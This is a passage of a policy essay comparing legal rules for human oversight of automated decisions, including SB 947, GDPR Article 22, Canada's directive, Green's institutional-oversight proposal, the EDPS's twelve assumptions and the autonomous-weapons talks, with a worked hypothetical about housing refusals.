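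Suppose warehouse software flags a worker for long idle periods and recommends dismissal, and her manager confirms it within seconds. The employer could argue that it didn't rely "solely" on the software, because the manager agreed, but would find it much harder to deny relying on it "primarily". Under a rule against primary reliance, the manager would have to look for other evidence, and might find a maintenance log showing that the worker's scanner was broken.

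Fisher Phillips' *California bills would require human review of AI firings* (2026) describes an early version of the bill that required a "natural person" to make the final decision. By itself, that wording would be easier to satisfy than a duty to corroborate, because the manager could comply by clicking a button. Describing the work a person must do can therefore protect the worker better than naming who decides.

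Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier No Robo Bosses bill in 2025. HR Dive reports that he shared the concern about unregulated automated decisions but thought the bill placed notification duties on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". The same objection could apply to the word "primarily" if courts read it broadly. If they read it narrowly, an employer could add a few token factors to a decision and claim the software was only one factor among many.

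| Rule | When a person must decide | What happens when the organisation adds a reviewer | What it should be able to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | When no exception permits a solely automated decision | The article stops applying if her part is real | That she took a real part |
| Canada's directive | At impact levels III and IV | The other duties remain | A published impact assessment |
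| Germany's section 35a | When the law leaves a choice or doesn't permit automation | The section stops applying if she decides | A law that permits automation and leaves no choice |
| UK Act | Mainly for some decisions using sensitive data | The safeguards stop applying if her involvement is meaningful | Meaningful involvement, or the safeguards |
| California's SB 947 | Before firing or disciplining a worker | Duties remain if the system was the primary basis | Review and corroboration |

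These rules differ in what they require and of whom. The texts alone can't show whether claimants or workers get better decisions under one rule than another.

### Green's proposal: prove it first

Green argues that governments should stop treating human oversight as a remedy for poor algorithms. He notes that legislators usually justify oversight with values such as dignity and rarely cite evidence that it works. The policy documents that do cite evidence usually include doubts about oversight, especially that people rely too much on the software.

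He proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages. An agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions must first justify it in writing, showing that the algorithm suits the decision, respects fundamental rights and is trustworthy. If the algorithm fails on any of these, adding human oversight doesn't make it acceptable. The agency must also provide evidence that its form of oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It then publishes the justification, and may use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

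The main change is to the burden of proof. Under most current rules, the cleaner has to find out that software mishandled her claim and show that the officer did nothing useful. Green's proposal requires the agency to show that the arrangement works before it affects anyone. It also has officials and the public consider whether to use the algorithm at all, which the officer with a queue of letters can't do.

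Critics could object that an agency keen to launch its software will design a favourable test. Officers may also read more carefully when they know researchers are watching, and a public body may approve a long technical report without understanding it. An outside tester and repeated checks after launch would help with the first two problems, but the third is harder to solve because public approval could become another formality.

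If overworked caseworkers make more mistakes than reviewers with software would, every month of delay for preparation also leaves some claimants worse off. Green would answer that nobody knows whether they do until the agency has compared the two.

### The EDPS's proposal: check twelve assumptions

The EDPS's 2025 paper describes twelve flawed assumptions that organisations make about human oversight, then discusses measures that could make oversight more effective. Most of the assumptions have an obvious counterpart among its recommendations, though the paper doesn't match them one to one.

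| Flawed assumption | A measure that responds to it |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions it was designed for | Prevent it from running outside them |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | Build an explicit trigger for doing so |
| Its output doesn't influence the reviewer | Record her view before showing her the output |
| A supervised process isn't automated | Presume that it is if staff rely heavily on the output |
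| The reviewer has the authority to decide | Make sure she has no reason to fear overriding |
| People and machines work better together | Give each a clear role and gather evidence |
| She has the means to override | Provide timely information and usable controls |
| Explanations improve oversight | Prefer models that people can follow for high-stakes decisions |
| Oversight makes up for a poor system | Test and correct the system before launch |
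| She knows what to do | Train her with examples of real failures |
| She is able to do it | Give her enough time and check her attention |
| She wants to reduce the risk | Relieve pressure for speed or profit, and involve the people affected |

The examples show that relying on a person to make the final decision can hide the assumption that the person is able to catch the system's errors. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, some of which were unsafe or incorrect. According to the EDPS, the providers relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it confidently. The system needed better testing, but the doctors' presence made this seem less urgent.

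In the Basque Country, police and judges have used the EPV-R tool to assess the risk of severe partner violence. The EDPS reports that they often lacked the training to interpret its scores and were unsure how to use them. A judge could therefore have had full authority to disregard a score but not known when to do so.

Some of the measures are themselves assumptions that need testing. The EDPS recommends having two people check important decisions, either one after the other or independently at the same time. Independent checks seem more promising, given how crews who worked together fared in the flight simulations. The EDPS says oversight should rest on empirical evidence, and it recommends outside audits. It cites one that found police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish tool for assessing domestic violence risk, in 95% of cases. Like any override rate, that figure can only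 help an auditor decide where to look more closely.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, whom the EDPS quotes, pointed out a more basic problem in 1983. Organisations install automation because it does a job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. If the operator can't judge the output even with time, training and a good screen, the measures in the table won't be enough, and the organisation will need another safeguard or a different system.

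The EDPS disclaims any legal interpretation, so its list of measures doesn't create duties. The measures would bind an agency only if a legislator or a buyer put them into a law or a contract.

### One clause rewritten twice

Suppose a housing law contains this clause:

> The agency shall ensure appropriate human oversight of automated refusals.

The agency could point to the officer who approves several hundred draft letters a day, and a court would have to decide whether her work was "appropriate". Following Green, the legislature could write instead:

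> The agency may use software to draft refusals only after it has published a report of tests showing that officers make fewer errors with the software than without it. The report must state how many wrong refusals the officers catch and how many correct ones they reverse. The agency may start using the software only after public review and approval of the report.

A clause based on the EDPS's measures would look quite different:

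> Before a refusal goes out, an officer with authority to change it must read the claimant's pay records and note her own conclusion before seeing the software's. The software must alert her when yearly and monthly income would lead to different results. The agency may not penalise officers for overriding the software, and must give them enough time to read each file. An outside auditor must test officers regularly with planted errors.

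In a hypothetical test, the agency tries both arrangements on 400 draft refusals with known answers, 40 of which are wrong. Officers using the original queue catch 16 of the 40 and wrongly reverse 18 of the 360 correct refusals. The 24 errors they miss and the 18 they introduce make 42, two more than if nobody had reviewed the drafts. Caseworkers without the software make 30 errors on the same files.

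The agency's officers did worse with the software than without it, so Green's clause would bar the agency from using the queue, though the vague clause would still allow it.

The agency then redesigns the officers' work to follow the EDPS clause. The officers now catch 30 wrong refusals and reverse 7 correct ones, leaving 10 + 7 = 17 errors. This is fewer than the caseworkers make, so the agency can ask for approval. In this example, the EDPS's measures improve the oversight, and Green's test shows whether the improvement is large enough.

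The EDPS clause helps the cleaner most on the day of the decision. The software alerts the officer to the conflict between the cleaner's yearly and monthly income, and the officer reads the payslips before seeing the word "refuse". Green's clause protects the cleaner earlier, because the agency can't use the queue on her claim at all. If the agency breaks either clause, she can point to a missing report or a missing note instead of arguing about what "appropriate" means.

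Both versions are still partly vague. Someone has to set a number for "enough time" or judge whether the time given was enough, and Green's clause leaves open who approves the report. But these questions are narrower than whether oversight was appropriate, and the agency can test how much time officers need.

### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have debated explicit wording longest for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that whoever activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The laws of war already require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions when using these weapons. The dispute is about whether to add rules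 specific to them.

Two phrases have shaped the argument. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and its January 2023 revision kept that standard. Campaigners have called for "meaningful human control" since 2013.

The American standard doesn't require a person to approve every attack. The United States told other governments in 2018 that the appropriate level of human judgment varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgment about using force doesn't require manual control. A ship's crew might switch on a gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself, since approving each shot would take too long. Their judgment about when and where to switch it on could meet the standard. A rule that a person must approve every shot would forbid the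 gun and leave the ship unprotected against those missiles.

Whether the crew has meaningful control depends on how the term is defined. The gun could meet the tracking and tracing conditions, but it would fail the stricter definition, which requires a person to approve each attack.

Talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under one of them, humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because accountability can't pass to machines. The principle doesn't specify how much a person must know or do before an attack.

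Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but left open whether the rules would be legally binding. Anews reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross cited a call to negotiate an instrument, made by 163 states in a UN committee the month before. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) adds that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement.

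The conference agreed only to two more years of work. The experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that a majority wanted binding rules and that the United States and Russia opposed them. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference used "develop".

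The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. But the UN Secretary-General had wanted such an instrument by the end of 2026. The Stop Killer Robots coalition called the mandate "watered-down".

The evidence that explicit wording prevents agreement is mixed. The experts had already agreed on substance, and the reported dispute at the conference was largely over legal force, so states may accept a sentence about human control as long as it doesn't bind them. But countries still differ over definitions, and the prospect of a treaty gives each of them more reason to care about the exact wording.

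The Red Cross wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. This might avoid part of the problem, because an inspector could examine what a weapon is designed to target without first deciding how much human control is meaningful. But "unpredictable" would still need a definition, and the proposal would do little to protect soldiers in a vehicle that a permitted weapon attacks.

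### Reasons to leave the wording vague

There are several good arguments for vague wording. Green describes an old tension in public administration between rules, which make decisions consistent, and standards, which leave room for unusual circumstances. Oversight laws face the same tension. A requirement to spend five minutes on every file would waste time on simple claims and allow too little time for a file with sixty pages of pay records. The word "appropriate" can cover both cases and can still apply when the software changes.

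Precise requirements can also easily become a formality. An officer can leave a file open for five minutes while she answers emails, and a manager can collect signed notes that all say "I considered the pay records". The agency then has better evidence of compliance, but the claimant is no better off. Green's warning about a false sense of security applies to detailed rules as well as vague ones.

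Testing results instead of procedures makes this harder, because an officer who idles for five minutes will still miss a planted error. But tests can also become a ritual if staff learn to recognise the test files, or if managers train them to catch only the errors that auditors usually plant.

Vague wording can also help people agree now and settle details later. Courts gave the word "solely" in the GDPR much of its practical meaning after the law was passed. If legislators had insisted on defining every form of human involvement, they might have passed nothing. But claimants then have to live with the uncertainty and pay for the lawsuits, while large organisations can usually afford to wait.

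The most serious objection is that an explicit rule can require a human decision where human involvement does harm. For example, it would force an office to keep the reviewer who increased the number of errors from 100 to 555. Pedestrians could die if a law required drivers to approve emergency braking.

This is a stronger objection to Canada's sentence than to Green's proposal. Canada's 2023 text requires a human decision at levels III and IV even if a machine would do better. Green would require evidence that the person helps, although he also opposes letting governments rely on automatic judgments. If the agency still owes a claimant an explanation and a chance to argue, it could provide both through a prompt review that can suspend the refusal, without asking an officer to approve every output.

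A legislature can also limit the rule to one kind of outcome. It could let software grant housing support by itself but require a person to decide any refusal. People who qualify would get their money sooner, and officers would have more time for cases in which someone could lose a home. The state would pay some claims by mistake, and legislators could decide openly how to weigh those errors against wrongful refusals.

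Many of these objections apply to making the assumption a permanent command. An agency can instead state it as a claim that evidence could overturn, such as "We assume that officers catch at least 70% of wrong refusals, and will suspend the system if tests show otherwise." The agency can then change the screen, the workload or the software. It can also drop the reviewer if she adds more errors than she removes and the claimant has other protection. Officials may dislike such a sentence because critics could use the number against them.

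Comparing countries wouldn't reliably show whether explicit wording reduces errors, because countries also differ in their courts, budgets and software. A government could learn more by introducing a new clause in some offices before others, choosing the order by lottery and putting the same test files into every office's queue. It would have to count the correct decisions that officers reversed as well as the errors they caught.
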